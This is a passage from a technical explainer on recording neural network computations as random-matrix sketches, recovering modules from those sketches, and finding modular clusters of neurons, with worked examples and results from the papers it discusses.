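1. The tuple sketch combines any $k$ sketches $s_1, \dots, s_k$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$:

$$s_{\text{tuple}}(s_1, \dots, s_k; w_1, \dots, w_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \left(\frac{I + R_i}{2}\right) s_i.$$

2. The attribute sketch $s_{\text{attr}}(\theta)$ is the one above, with its two matrices per module.

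3. The input sketch of an object $\theta$ combines the sketches of the objects $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ that fed it, using their importance weights:

$$s_{\text{input}}(\theta) = s_{\text{tuple}}\big(s_{\text{object}}(\theta_1), \dots, s_{\text{object}}(\theta_k); w_1, \dots, w_k\big).$$

4. The object sketch joins an object's attributes to its inputs, and marks the result with a third matrix for the module:

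$$s_{\text{object}}(\theta) = \left(\frac{I + R_{M(\theta),0}}{2}\right) s_{\text{tuple}}\big(s_{\text{attr}}(\theta), s_{\text{input}}(\theta); \tfrac12, \tfrac12\big).$$

5. The overall sketch, which the network returns, is the input sketch of the output module's own object:

$$s_{\text{overall}} = s_{\text{input}}(\text{output}).$$

In the room example, the calculation starts with the edges. Their only inputs are raw pixels, which have no sketch, so an edge's input sketch is the zero vector. The cat's input sketch combines the ten edge sketches, and the cat's object sketch combines that input sketch with the cat's attributes. The overall sketch combines the object sketches of the cat and the other top-level objects. The position matrices $R_i$ differ from level to level, so the second input to the cat is marked differently from the second input to the output module.

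The overall sketch leaves out the output module's own attribute sketch because that module runs on every input. Its constant vector would appear in every overall sketch and make unrelated rooms look alike.

The choice of matrices determines what comes out of the sketch, up to noise and a known scale factor. When the objects being added together have equal effective weights, the main possibilities are these:

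| Multiply $s_{\text{overall}}$ by | Result |
|---|---|
| $R_{\text{edge},1}^T$ | Sum of all the edges' attribute vectors |
| $R_{\text{edge},2}^T$ | Number of edges, in the first entry |
| $R_{\text{edge},1}^T R_{\text{cat},0}^T$ | Sum of the attribute vectors of edges that fed a cat |
| $R_{\text{edge},1}^T$ and the transposes of all the matrices on the path to one edge | That edge's attribute vector |

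The third row shows why the object sketch needs $R_{M,0}$, which ties the edges to the cat that used them. The sketch therefore contains information about both the communication graph and the modules' outputs.

### Effective weight and the three guarantees

How well one can read an object depends on how much it contributed to the output. The *effective weight* of an object is the product of the importance weights along the path from it to the output. In an example from Ghazi and colleagues, an edge is 10% responsible for a cat and the cat makes up 50% of the output, so the edge's effective weight is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, or 5%. If a chair module also used the edge, the edge would have a separate effective weight for the path through the chair. An object with no path to the output does not appear in the overall sketch, so a module can run without being recorded there.

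Three theorems describe what a reader who knows the matrices can recover. The level of interference, $\delta$, is $1/\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic factors. $O(\delta)$ means at most some constant times $\delta$. Each guarantee holds with high probability over the random choice of matrices, for objects at a fixed depth in the network.

- *Attribute recovery.* One can estimate the attribute vector of an object with effective weight $w$ to within $O(\delta/w)$ in every entry. This requires either that no other object in the sketch came from the same module, or that the reader knows the object's position at each step of the path.
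- *Similarity.* If two overall sketches share no modules, their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is at most $O(\delta)$. If one contains an object of effective weight $w$ and the other an object of effective weight $\bar w$ from the same module, the dot product is at least a constant times $w\bar w$, minus $O(\delta)$. And if two sketches differ only in their objects' attributes, each by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, the sketches are at most $\epsilon/2$ apart.
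- *Counting.* If all the objects from one module have the same effective weight $w$, one can estimate their number to within $O(\delta/w)$, and the sum of their attribute vectors to within $O(\delta/w)$ in every entry.

Rounding can make some of these answers exact. A count is a whole number, so rounding removes any error below one half. It also works for attributes if the modules output only certain values, such as multiples of 0.1, and the error is small compared with the gaps between them.

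The similarity guarantee is weak for minor objects. If the only kind of object two rooms share has an effective weight of 5% in each, then $w\bar w$ is 0.0025, which the noise can hide completely at $\delta = 0.01$.

A small addition to the attribute sketch lets a reader identify individual objects exactly. Each object gets a random signature with only a few nonzero entries, all of the same known size, and the module uses another matrix to encode it in the sketch. Because each entry can take only two values, a reader can recover the signature exactly from a noisy estimate. A system can also save space by keeping only the first part of an old sketch. The same recovery methods still work, but with larger errors.

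### What depth costs

Fixing the depth hides some large constants. Ghazi and colleagues define an object's depth as the number of objects on the path, including the output, so the cat has depth two and the edges have depth three. In the full version of the attribute theorem, the error at depth $h$ includes an extra factor of $2^{3h}h$. The exponent comes from the three transparent matrices at each level, each of which halves the copy one wants to read. The weights of one half inside the object sketch add a fourth halving.

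A rough calculation shows how much vectors shrink on their way into the overall sketch. Suppose a cat and a chair each make up half of the output, ten edges feed the cat equally, and the matrices are orthonormal. Substituting the formulas into each other shows that the cat's vector is halved five times and multiplied by its weight of one half, so it reaches the overall sketch at 1/64 of its original strength. An edge's vector is halved nine times and multiplied by an effective weight of 5%, which leaves about 1/10,000.

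The whole sketch has a length of about 0.09, so with 10,000 dimensions the interference is roughly 0.0009 per entry. Reading the cat requires multiplying everything by 64, which raises the typical error to 0.06. This is worse than the single-level sketch's 0.01, but still usable. Reading an edge requires multiplying by about 10,000, which raises the typical error to 9, even though no entry of an attribute vector can exceed 1. Even the count of ten edges would be off by about 9.

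The error falls only with the square root of the dimension, so reducing it to 0.1 for the edge would take about 80 million dimensions. A reader could reduce the error somewhat by averaging the copies of the same vector that the transparent matrices leave in the sketch, but the estimate still suggests that sketches of practical length would mainly describe the top of the network. The 2019 paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it has no measurements to compare with this estimate.

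Wide layers are a problem too. Deng, Fryer and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Hierarchical Lifelong Learning with a Sketch-based Modular Architecture*, note that when a tuple has very many members, only a kind of average of them can be recovered, unless a particular member has a high enough relative weight. They give the dimension required for one layer as about $k m \log N$, where $N$ is the number of modules, $k$ is the number that produce an output on a given input, and $m$ is the length of each output. If 100 modules out of a million run and each returns 50 numbers, the layer's record needs on the order of 100,000 numbers, compared with 50 million if it reserved space for every module.

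A plain list of the 100 modules' outputs would take only 5,000 numbers and 100 module names, so a sketch is compact compared with the whole network but not necessarily compared with a well-organised log. Ghazi and colleagues consider storing structured data instead, but argue that sketches give finer control over the trade-off between accuracy and space, and that a vector of real numbers fits better with machine-learning models. For instance, two sketches can be compared with a single dot product, and another network can take a sketch as input. Panigrahy, Wang and Zaheer (2021), in *Sketch based Memory for Neural Networks*, later proposed a network that uses sketch-based memory at every layer.

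### What the developer has to supply

The mechanism works on a network that has already been trained, and it doesn't change the network's ordinary output. To produce a sketch, the developer needs:

- a division of the network into modules
- each module's output while the network runs
- the communication graph for the current input
- an importance weight for each connection
- the random matrices.

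Anyone who wants to read the sketch by the methods above also needs the matrices. (The next section covers what one can learn from many sketches without them, which requires a special kind of random matrix in place of the orthonormal ones.)

The division into modules is the hardest item on this list. Panigrahy (2019), in *How does the Mind store Information?*, calls it "a major assumption", because the networks that people train are far from having a modular interpretation. He suggests looking for modules at places where little information crosses, or treating each layer as a module. In their summary of the work, Ghazi and colleagues propose using the kernels of a convolutional network, the small filters it applies across an image, as modules.

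Sketching does not test such a division, because the formulas work equally well on arbitrary groups of neurons. If two developers weigh the same connections differently, they will get different sketches of the same computation, and the objects they can read accurately will differ.

Another way to meet these requirements is to build the network out of modules from the start. Deng and colleagues propose a method that creates the modules and their connections during training. Each training example is labelled with its task, and the system trains a module for each task. Once some modules are accurate enough, it tries small combinations of them as extra inputs to modules for harder tasks. It keeps the combinations that work, which gives a record of which modules feed which. The number of training steps in their guarantee grows as $N^{1+r}$ for $N$ tasks that each depend on at most $r$ others,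 and this factor is a million for 100 tasks and $r = 2$.

An outside observer can't obtain a sketch from ordinary inputs and outputs, and one who receives a sketch from the developer has to trust that it describes the computation that took place. *DiFR* (2025) presents a related technique for checking language models. The provider running the model uses a random projection to turn its internal activations into short fingerprints, and records them. Someone with a copy of the claimed model can produce fingerprints for the same text and measure their distance from the provider's. A large distance indicates that the provider ran something else, such as a cheaper version with less precise weights. Someone could check a sketch in the same way by running the modules again, but only with access to the modules.

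## The learnability theorem: what is proved and under which assumptions

Suppose an observer has many sketches, each with the input and output it belongs to, but not the random matrices used to make them. The reading methods of the previous section no longer work, because they all start by multiplying by a known matrix. Ghazi and colleagues prove that the observer can work out the matrices from the sketches, unpack the sketches, and use the contents to train a copy of any module that meets two conditions.

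Let $N$ be three times the number of modules, or three times the largest number of objects in any communication graph, whichever is greater. A network with 100 modules that never produces more than 100 objects at once has $N = 300$. The theorem (Theorem 5 in the 2019 paper) covers networks of constant depth, meaning that the depth does not grow with $N$. The two conditions on the module are:

1. *Robust learnability.* Some algorithm can learn the module from $\alpha$ examples of its inputs and outputs, even if every number in those examples is off by up to a constant $\varepsilon$. Here $\alpha$ is polynomial in $N$.
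2. *Sufficient weight.* On at least a fraction $\beta$ of the network's inputs, the module produces an object, and every object that feeds into it has an effective weight of at least $w$. The fraction can be small, but no smaller than one over a polynomial in $N$.

With high probability, the observer can then learn the module from a number of sketches that is polynomial in $N$. Each sketch needs a dimension of $\mathrm{poly}(1/w, 1/\varepsilon) \cdot \log^2 N$. This dimension grows slowly with the number of modules, roughly tripling when $N$ goes from $300$ to $30{,}000$. Reducing $w$ or $\varepsilon$ can increase it far more, because the theorem doesn't specify the degree of the polynomial in $1/w$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

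The second part of the theorem concerns the communication graph. If the observer also knows that the graph is a fixed tree, they can identify the part made up of objects that each have effective weight $w$ on a fraction $\beta$ of the inputs.

In the proof, the number of sketches is $(\alpha/\beta)\log N$. Suppose the module takes $\alpha = 1{,}000$ examples to learn and is active, with enough weight, on a fraction $\beta = 0.01$ of inputs. With $N = 300$ and natural logarithms, and ignoring constants, this gives about 570,000 sketches. About 5,700 of them should contain a usable example, so the observer is very unlikely to get fewer than 1,000. A module active on one input in a million would take 5.7 billion sketches.

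### What the conditions leave out

The first condition is a strong assumption. The theorem establishes that the sketches supply suitable examples for any module that can be learned from such examples, but not that any particular module is learnable. If a module computes a pseudorandom function, its sketches show its outputs on the recorded inputs but don't help the observer predict its output on a new input.

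How much the theorem helps depends on how finely the developer divides the network into modules, because a network that is hard to learn as a whole can consist of parts that are easy to learn. For example, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient observer can learn certain ReLU networks with six hidden layers from queries. But each layer only computes weighted sums and applies ReLU, so an observer with a record of the layer's inputs and outputs can usually find a neuron's weights by linear regression on the examples where it was active. The theorem therefore doesn't help if the developer treats the whole network as one module, but it can help if each layer is a module and the developer puts the layers' outputs into the format the theorem requires.

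The second condition excludes modules that hardly ever run or hardly matter, such as a module that produces an object only when its input matches a secret 60-bit string.

Ghazi and colleagues also assume that all objects from one module lie at the same depth, which excludes a chain that runs the same doubling module twice. The developer can avoid this restriction by treating the two runs as separate modules, but the sketches then no longer record that both runs use the same module.

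### Dictionary learning

The proof starts from a known problem called *dictionary learning*. An observer sees only a series of products $y = Rx$ and has to recover both the fixed matrix $R$, called the dictionary, and each vector $x$.

For example, suppose the dictionary has columns $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and each $x$ has a single nonzero entry. The observer might see $(3, 3)$, $(2, -2)$ and $(-5, -5)$. These points lie on two lines through the origin, whose directions give the two columns. But $(3, 3)$ could be 3 times $(1, 1)$ or $-3$ times $(-1, -1)$, and the points don't determine the order of the columns. Standard dictionary learning therefore recovers the entries of $x$ only up to their order and signs.

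That isn't good enough for sketches, because they are nested. Each round's output vectors are the observations for the next round, which looks for patterns at particular places in them. Shuffled entries or wrong signs would destroy those patterns. Any inaccuracy in $x$ also becomes noise in the next round.

Standard methods also need $x$ to be *sparse*, which means that most of its entries are zero. Attribute vectors and sketches need not be. Ghazi and colleagues therefore design their own random matrices and prove a version of dictionary learning that works for them (Theorem 4). The observations in it have the form

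$$y = [R_1\, R_2 \cdots R_N]\,x + z_1 + z_\infty,$$

where the brackets mean that the $N$ matrices stand side by side. If the sketch has dimension $d$, then $x$ has $d$ entries for each matrix. The theorem allows two kinds of noise. The entries of $z_1$ can be uneven, but their absolute values add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{d}$. Every entry of $z_\infty$ is at most some small $\epsilon_h$, where $h$ counts the rounds.

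The algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, recovers every entry of $x$ to within a larger error $\epsilon_{h+1}$. It also approximately recovers every column that was multiplied by a large enough entry of $x$ in at least one observation. The numbering of the matrices remains ambiguous, so the observer might recover the module that detects cats as module 17, with no label saying what it detects. Looking at the pictures in which module 17 was active should show this.

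### Labels inside the random matrices

The algorithm can recover the order and the signs because the matrices contain their own labels. Each column consists of many short blocks, and each block is nonzero only with a small probability $q$. All the nonzero entries have the same size and differ only in sign. A nonzero block has three parts:

- a random string, which is the same in every nonzero block of the column
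- a column signature, which gives the column's number in binary, with $-1$ in place of 0
- a matrix signature, which is the same for every column of the matrix.

Each part is also multiplied by a new random sign in every block. The column signature includes two more bits that record the signs of the other two parts.

Suppose the matrices are scaled so that their nonzero entries are $+1$ and $-1$. If only one column contributes to a block, and its entry in $x$ is 0.3, every number in that block of $y$ is 0.3 or $-0.3$. If two columns contribute, with entries 0.3 and 0.2, the block contains numbers of size 0.5 and 0.1. To read the labels, the algorithm therefore looks for blocks in which all the numbers have nearly the same size. It checks that the same random string appears in enough other blocks of the same observation, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Then it uses the two signatures to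 identify which matrix and column the block came from.

A negative entry in $x$ reverses every sign in the block. The column signature always starts with $+1$, so the algorithm can restore its signs and read it first. One of its bits gives the correct sign of the matrix signature's first entry. If the observed sign differs, the entry in $x$ was negative.

This works without sparsity because $x$ has bounded length. A vector of length one has at most 100 entries of size 0.1 or more, however many entries it has. Since most blocks are zero, two large entries seldom fall in the same block, and the many small ones add only a little noise.

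These matrices are only approximately orthonormal. They preserve lengths and keep different modules' contributions separate, with errors of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic factors, so someone who has the matrices can still read the sketches as before.

### Unpacking a sketch level by level

In the overall sketch, the top-level object in position $i$ contributes

$$\frac{w_i}{2}\,(s_i + R_i s_i),$$

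where $s_i$ is the object's own sketch. Dictionary learning recovers $s_i$ from the marked copy, $R_i s_i$. The unmarked copies count as noise of the first kind, and the theorem can tolerate them because every sketch has a bounded length. For the picture of the room, the unpacking goes like this:

1. Undoing the position matrices gives the sketches of the cat and the other top-level objects, each multiplied by half its importance weight.
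2. Undoing the cat module's matrix $R_{\text{cat},0}$ gives a combined sketch of the cat's attributes and inputs. The same matrix turns up whenever there is a cat, so the observer can match cats across sketches.
3. Undoing two more position matrices separates the attribute sketch from the input sketch.
4. Undoing the matrices inside those two gives the cat's attribute vector and the constant vector $e_1$ from the first, and the sketches of the ten edges from the second.

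The observer then repeats steps 2 to 4 on each edge's sketch. The seventh round of dictionary learning recovers the edges' attribute vectors.

After the fourth round, the observer has some vectors and doesn't know which are attribute vectors and which are sketches. Only sketches can be unpacked further. The observer can tell them apart using the vector $e_1 = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, whose whole length is in its first entry, because random matrices have spread each sketch's length over all its entries. Of the vectors that came from the cat, the observer picks the one with the largest first entry. That vector and its partner must have come from the attribute sketch, and the rest are sketches.

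The observer takes whichever vector in the pair has the larger first entry to be $e_1$. This choice is wrong only if the attribute vector is very close to $e_1$, and then swapping the two makes little difference. Both vectors have shrunk by the same factor, so dividing the other vector by the first entry of the one taken to be $e_1$ restores the attribute vector to its proper length. The observer doesn't need to know the importance weights.

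Some vectors are too faint to use. According to the proof, the recovered $e_1$ of an object with effective weight $w_\theta$ at depth $h$ has a first entry of

$$w_\theta \, 2^{-2h+1},$$

give or take the recovery error. An edge with effective weight 0.05 is at depth three, which gives about 0.0016. The algorithm compares this with a threshold of $3w/2^H$, where $H$ is three times the depth of the network. With $w = 0.05$ and $H = 9$, the threshold is about 0.0003 and the recovery error is at most 0.0001, so the edge passes comfortably. If none of the vectors from an object reaches the threshold, the algorithm discards them all, along with anything further down. Any object it loses in this way has an effective weight below $w$, so the theorem never covered it.

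Most of the discarded vectors were already empty, because dictionary learning returns one vector for each of the $N$ matrices, including matrices the network did not use. In the example above, a single round turns 570,000 sketches into 171 million vectors.

### From vectors to a trained copy

Whenever a cat and its edges all survive, the cat module's output and the attribute vectors it took as input give the observer one training example. The proof sets the error levels so that every number in the example is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. The observer collects these examples from all the sketches and runs the learning algorithm that the first condition assumes. The edge module's inputs are raw pixels, which have no sketch, so the observer has to take them from the recorded picture.

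The result is a function that imitates the cat module on the kinds of input the module received while the sketches were being made. Its weights and architecture may differ from the module's. The invertible-map ambiguity disappears because the sketches record the values passed between modules, so an alternative that passes different values no longer fits the sketches.

An observer who has the matrices can skip the dictionary learning and read the attribute vectors directly. A developer willing to add sketches to a network could presumably provide the matrices too. The observer's task would then be simpler than in the full theorem: read slightly noisy inputs and outputs from each sketch and fit each module to them.

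### Why the depth has to be constant

By the proof's formula, an object of effective weight 0.05 shrinks from 0.0016 at depth three to 0.0001 at depth five.

The true figures appear to be lower. The formula allows for two halvings per level, but the calculation in the previous section gave four. At depth five, about four parts in ten million would then remain. Correcting this would change the constants in the proof but not the theorem, since any such factor is constant when the depth is constant.

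Accuracy is a bigger problem. To guarantee an error of $\epsilon_{h+1}$ after a round, the proof requires the error before that round to be about $\epsilon_{h+1}^c$, for some large constant $c$. Even with $c = 2$, an error of 0.01 at the end requires 0.0001 one round earlier, $10^{-8}$ two rounds earlier and $10^{-16}$ three rounds earlier. The edges take seven rounds, so the first round would have to be accurate to $10^{-128}$, which no sketch that fits in a computer could achieve.

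The theorem requires only that these quantities be polynomial at a fixed depth, and they all still are. Ghazi and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and an implementation might do far better than the guarantee. But the paper's conclusion lists using sketches to learn a teacher network as future work. The theorem is best read as a proof that sketches contain enough information for an efficient algorithm to recover the modules, not as a practical method.

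### Modules, graph and routing rule

The theorem has different consequences for the three things an observer might want to recover.

The theorem covers the modules' functions whether or not the graph is fixed. Each training example concerns one module and its inputs, so the rest of the network can be arranged differently for the network's next input.

The theorem covers the communication graph only if the observer knows that the graph is a fixed tree, and then only the part with enough weight on enough inputs. The restriction to trees is mild, because repeating shared objects expands any fixed graph into a tree. However, the observer then can't tell directly whether the network computed a repeated object once or twice.

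The theorem does not cover the routing rule, because the setup places no limits on it.

The proof also suggests, though the theorem does not state, that an observer should be able to see the heavy connections on each recorded input even when the graph changes between inputs. Unpacking a sketch shows which objects came out of which, whether or not other sketches have the same arrangement. For example, the observer could see that ten edges fed into the cat in one photograph and eight in the next. Someone could then try to learn the routing rule from the inputs and their graphs. This might work for a rule of a simple known form, like the softmax gates discussed earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

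In a blog post about the paper, Ghazi and colleagues write that one can approximately recover the network's wiring from enough pairs of inputs and sketches. They leave out the conditions about fixed trees and effective weight, so someone who reads only the post could easily conclude that the theorem recovers any wiring.

### Why this is not recovery from behaviour

Every step of the proof works on sketches, and Ghazi and colleagues knew of no general way to avoid using them. The theorem therefore does not show that modules can be recovered from a network's inputs and outputs alone.

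The paper presents sketches as an option for *model distillation*, in which one network learns from another. At one extreme, the student network gets only the original data, and at the other, it gets every number the teacher network computes. A sketch falls in between because it contains a compressed, noisy version of the teacher's intermediate results.

If the cryptographic assumptions behind the hardness results hold, no efficient method can learn networks in general from input-output pairs alone. The exceptions, such as mixtures of experts with Gaussian inputs, depend on assumptions about the form of the network. Theorem 5 assumes much less about the form of each module and relies on the trace instead.

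### From recovering modules to building them

Later work with sketches has taken a somewhat different direction. Ghazi and colleagues had suggested growing a network by finding clusters of similar sketches and training a new module on each. Panigrahy gives the example of someone who has just seen their first few tigers. The sketches of the tigers would lie close together, and the system could use them to create a tiger module.

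Deng and colleagues developed this into an architecture in 2021. They point out that the original sketches assume a kind of network that nobody had an algorithm for constructing from training data. Their system stores modules in a table and chooses the module for each sketch with a *locality-sensitive hash*, a function that tends to send similar items to the same slot. When sketches keep arriving at an empty slot, the system starts training a module there.

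This problem differs from the one in Theorem 5 because the system builds its own modules rather than recovering those of an existing network. But both results rely on the learner seeing intermediate results. Here, the labelled examples of simpler tasks provide them, much as a trace does.

The guarantee also weakens with depth, as in Theorem 5. The permitted error grows by a factor of $2rC$ at each level, where $r$ is the number of other tasks a task can depend on and $C$ is a constant of the training method. With $r = 2$ and $C = 1$, an error of 0.1% at the bottom can become 6.4% three levels up.

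Unlike the 2019 paper, this one has experiments. In the first, each of $K$ basic tasks is to decide which side of a random plane a point with 100 coordinates lies on, and the final task is to multiply the $K$ answers together. Deng and colleagues call this learning an intersection of halfspaces, although if the answers are $+1$ and $-1$, the product is their parity. One large network trained only on the final answer failed once $K$ reached 7. The modular system, which also had labels for the individual planes, still performed well at $K = 10$.

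The second experiment used images of five handwritten digits in a row. A single convolutional network read the whole number correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the modular system. The modular system again had extra labels, here for single digits and for each digit's position in the image.

Both experiments support the idea that intermediate results can turn a hard learning problem into several easy ones, but they don't separate the benefit of the extra labels from that of the modular design. They also don't test sketches, because their simplified algorithm passes the modules' outputs along directly.

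Deng and colleagues also prove a theorem for tasks without explicit labels, which includes a limited form of learned routing. They assume that some fixed but unknown subset of the earlier modules' outputs always identifies which module should handle an example. The system learns which outputs to use by traversing a decision tree and tracking the rewards.

In their proof, the system chooses its branches at random until it has very probably tried the best path, then settles on the path with the highest reward. The number of steps is at most on the order of

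$$\ell\, G M \cdot 2^{O(r^2 + r\log(N/r))},$$

where $N$ is now the number of tasks, $\ell$ is the height of the hierarchy of tasks, $G$ bounds the total number of situations that need their own module, and $M$ is the number of examples needed to train one. For a small fixed $r$ this is polynomial in $N$, but it grows very quickly as tasks come to depend on more of the others. The rule is learnable here because a few recorded outputs determine the choice of module, an assumption that Theorem 5 does not make.

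## Finding modules when the weights can be read

The sketching method of Ghazi and colleagues works with any division of a network into modules, even a useless one, so someone has to find a good division first. Having all the weights helps, because an observer can also silence parts of the network and measure what changes, but they still need a criterion for a good division. Researchers have tried several criteria, which often pick out different groups of neurons in the same network.

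### Cutting a graph of neurons

The simplest criterion uses only the strength of the connections. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) represents a network as a graph with neurons as nodes. Each edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. A good division of the graph has strong edges within clusters and weak edges between them.

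Filan and colleagues score a division into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, adds up the edge weights of every neuron in the cluster, so an edge between two members counts twice. A lower n-cut means that the clusters are more cleanly separated.

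Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D with these weights:

| | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 4 | 1 |
| from B | −1 | 4 |

Ignoring the minus sign, each neuron's edges add up to 5. The main ways to divide the four neurons in two score as follows:

- {A, C} and {B, D}: $2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4$
- {A} and {B, C, D}: $5/5 + 5/15 \approx 1.33$
- {A, D} and {B, C}: $8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6$
- {A, B} and {C, D}: $10/10 + 10/10 = 2$

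The first division is better. Its n-cut divided by the number of clusters is 0.2, so on average 20% of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it.

Nobody can try every division of a large network, and finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always succeeds. Filan and colleagues use an approximation called *spectral clustering*:

1. Form the matrix $I - D^{-1}A$, where $A$ is the table of edge weights between all pairs of neurons and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total.
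2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the factor.)
3. Use each neuron's entries in those eigenvectors as its coordinates.
4. Group neurons whose coordinates are close together.

The two smallest eigenvalues in the example are 0 and 0.4, and their eigenvectors, with the neurons in alphabetical order, are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. A and C are therefore at $(1, 1)$ and B and D at $(1, -1)$, so grouping the neurons that share a point gives the best division.

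Any uneven set of weights will cluster to some degree, so a low n-cut may be weak evidence of modules. As a control, Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the result. In a third of the shuffles of the four weights above, the two 4s end up in different rows and columns, and the best n-cut is again 0.4. In the rest, it is about 1.1. A score of 0.4 is good but not surprising for these four weights.

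### Better than chance, but far from separate

Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers and divided each into 12 clusters. Their main fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. They measured some networks before and after *pruning*, which here removed the 90% of weights closest to zero, and trained some with *dropout*, which silences random neurons during training. They also tested large published networks, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, that classify photographs. Dividing their n-cuts by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of it:

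| Network | As trained | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, before pruning | 84% | 85% |
| Fully connected, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Fully connected, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 87% | 84% |
| VGG-16 | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 34% | 35% |

The fully connected networks in the table beat all 50 of their shuffled versions in every run, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 each beat 100, so chance doesn't explain the difference. But the difference is small, and the interfaces of most clusters were far from narrow. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". ResNet-50's low share is probably partly due to its depth, since a cluster in a deep network can contain several whole layers.

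The result also depends on the number of clusters. It held for 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but with two clusters, none of 40 pruned networks scored better than all of its shuffles. This is probably because the best-scoring way to split a layered network in two is to cut between two layers, and shuffling weights within layers doesn't change that cut's score.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one version, the two digits were always the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so reading each half separately would help. After pruning, the networks that added digits had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled versions. The gap was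 much smaller for the networks that named a repeated digit, at 8.92 against 9.04.

That fits the hypothesis, but another of their experiments shows that clusters can form without any natural subtasks. They gave networks 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. A network can only memorise such data, yet those that did scored 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffled versions, much like the networks that recognised single digits. Networks given 60,000 random images, too many to memorise, were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Clustering therefore seems to accompany any kind of learning, whether or not the task has parts.

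A more basic defect is that the n-cut can change when the network's function doesn't. For instance, the harmless rescaling of ReLU neurons can make A's outgoing weights ten times larger, so its edges to C and D weigh 40 and 10. If we count only the edges among the four neurons, the n-cut of {A, C} and {B, D} rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

### Training for separate clusters

To train networks with stronger clusters, Filan and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. It applies to three of the small eigenvalues used in spectral clustering, which indicate how easily a graph can be divided into weakly connected groups. To deal with the rescaling problem, they gave every hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias the same overall size. In small pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

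A method that takes less computation changes only the starting weights. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After training and pruning, the share of weight leaving a cluster was 48% instead of 74%, with no loss of accuracy. The method did little for convolutional networks.

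Even where it worked, the tags were random, so the method drew the boundaries before the network had learned anything. Nothing in the method makes a cluster take on its own subtask. Béna and Goodman later found that two groups of neurons specialised sharply only when they had almost no connections between them. A network in which 48% of the weight crosses between clusters is far more interconnected than that.

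### Neurons with the same partners

Neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other, so another approach groups them by which neurons in adjacent layers they connect to. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, count a connection as present only if its weight is above a threshold. They assume that neurons in the same *community* have similar probabilities of connecting to each neuron in the layers before and after. They estimate these probabilities and the communities together by expectation-maximisation.

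Watanabe and colleagues tested their method on a problem with a known answer. Three separate networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs, generated three sets of data. The researchers merged the data and trained one larger network on all of it, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Their method split the trained network back into three independent parts.

They then made the problem harder by adding links between the three original networks, each joining a whole group of neurons in one layer to a group in the next. Only 12 such links between different networks are possible. The method still separated the neurons almost correctly with up to seven links added, but failed with eight or more. This is encouraging, though a network trained on three unrelated problems is about the easiest case one could design.

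Nobody knows the true modules of a network trained on real data, so Watanabe and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. They trained 300 networks at a time and checked whether the more modular ones predicted better. On the merged data they did, with correlations between modularity and error as strong as −0.61. For networks that predicted statistics about Japanese municipalities, modularity and error were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

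After finding the communities, the method uses a threshold to decide which of them to link, and the resulting map changes greatly with that threshold. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) acknowledges this and proposes measuring each community's role instead. Its method measures how much an input matters to a community by replacing that input with its average value and recording how much the community's activity changes. It measures how much the community matters to an output by replacing the activity of the community's neurons with their averages and recording how much the output changes. These measurements show what a community depends on and what depends on it, but they don't give the function that connects the two.

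### Do clusters have jobs of their own?

A direct test is to damage a cluster and see what the network can no longer do. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) did this with clusters from several image classifiers. It split each cluster by layer and compared the effect of damaging each piece with the effect of damaging 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Without that comparison, a large cluster would look important just because of its size.

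An unusual number of the pieces were important, meaning that silencing them reduced accuracy more than silencing random groups did. In VGG-16, silencing a typical piece from clusters based on the weights caused an accuracy loss roughly 40–50% larger than silencing a random group. In a similar network trained on small images, the loss was only about half that from silencing a random group. Clustering can therefore find some important groups even when most of the groups it finds are less important than random ones.

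Hod and colleagues also asked whether the neurons in a piece do related work. They searched for a single image that would strongly excite all of them. Such images generally excited the neurons in a piece more than those in a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a piece respond to related features of the input. But the effects of damaging a piece were not concentrated on particular labels. If anything, they were spread more evenly across labels than the effects of damaging a random group.

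So there is some evidence of specialisation, but not of a cat module. Hod and colleagues recommend using the tests to screen for groups worth studying. They note that the tests neither identify a group's subtask nor show how the groups relate to one another, so the modules' functions and the communication graph would still have to be found.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

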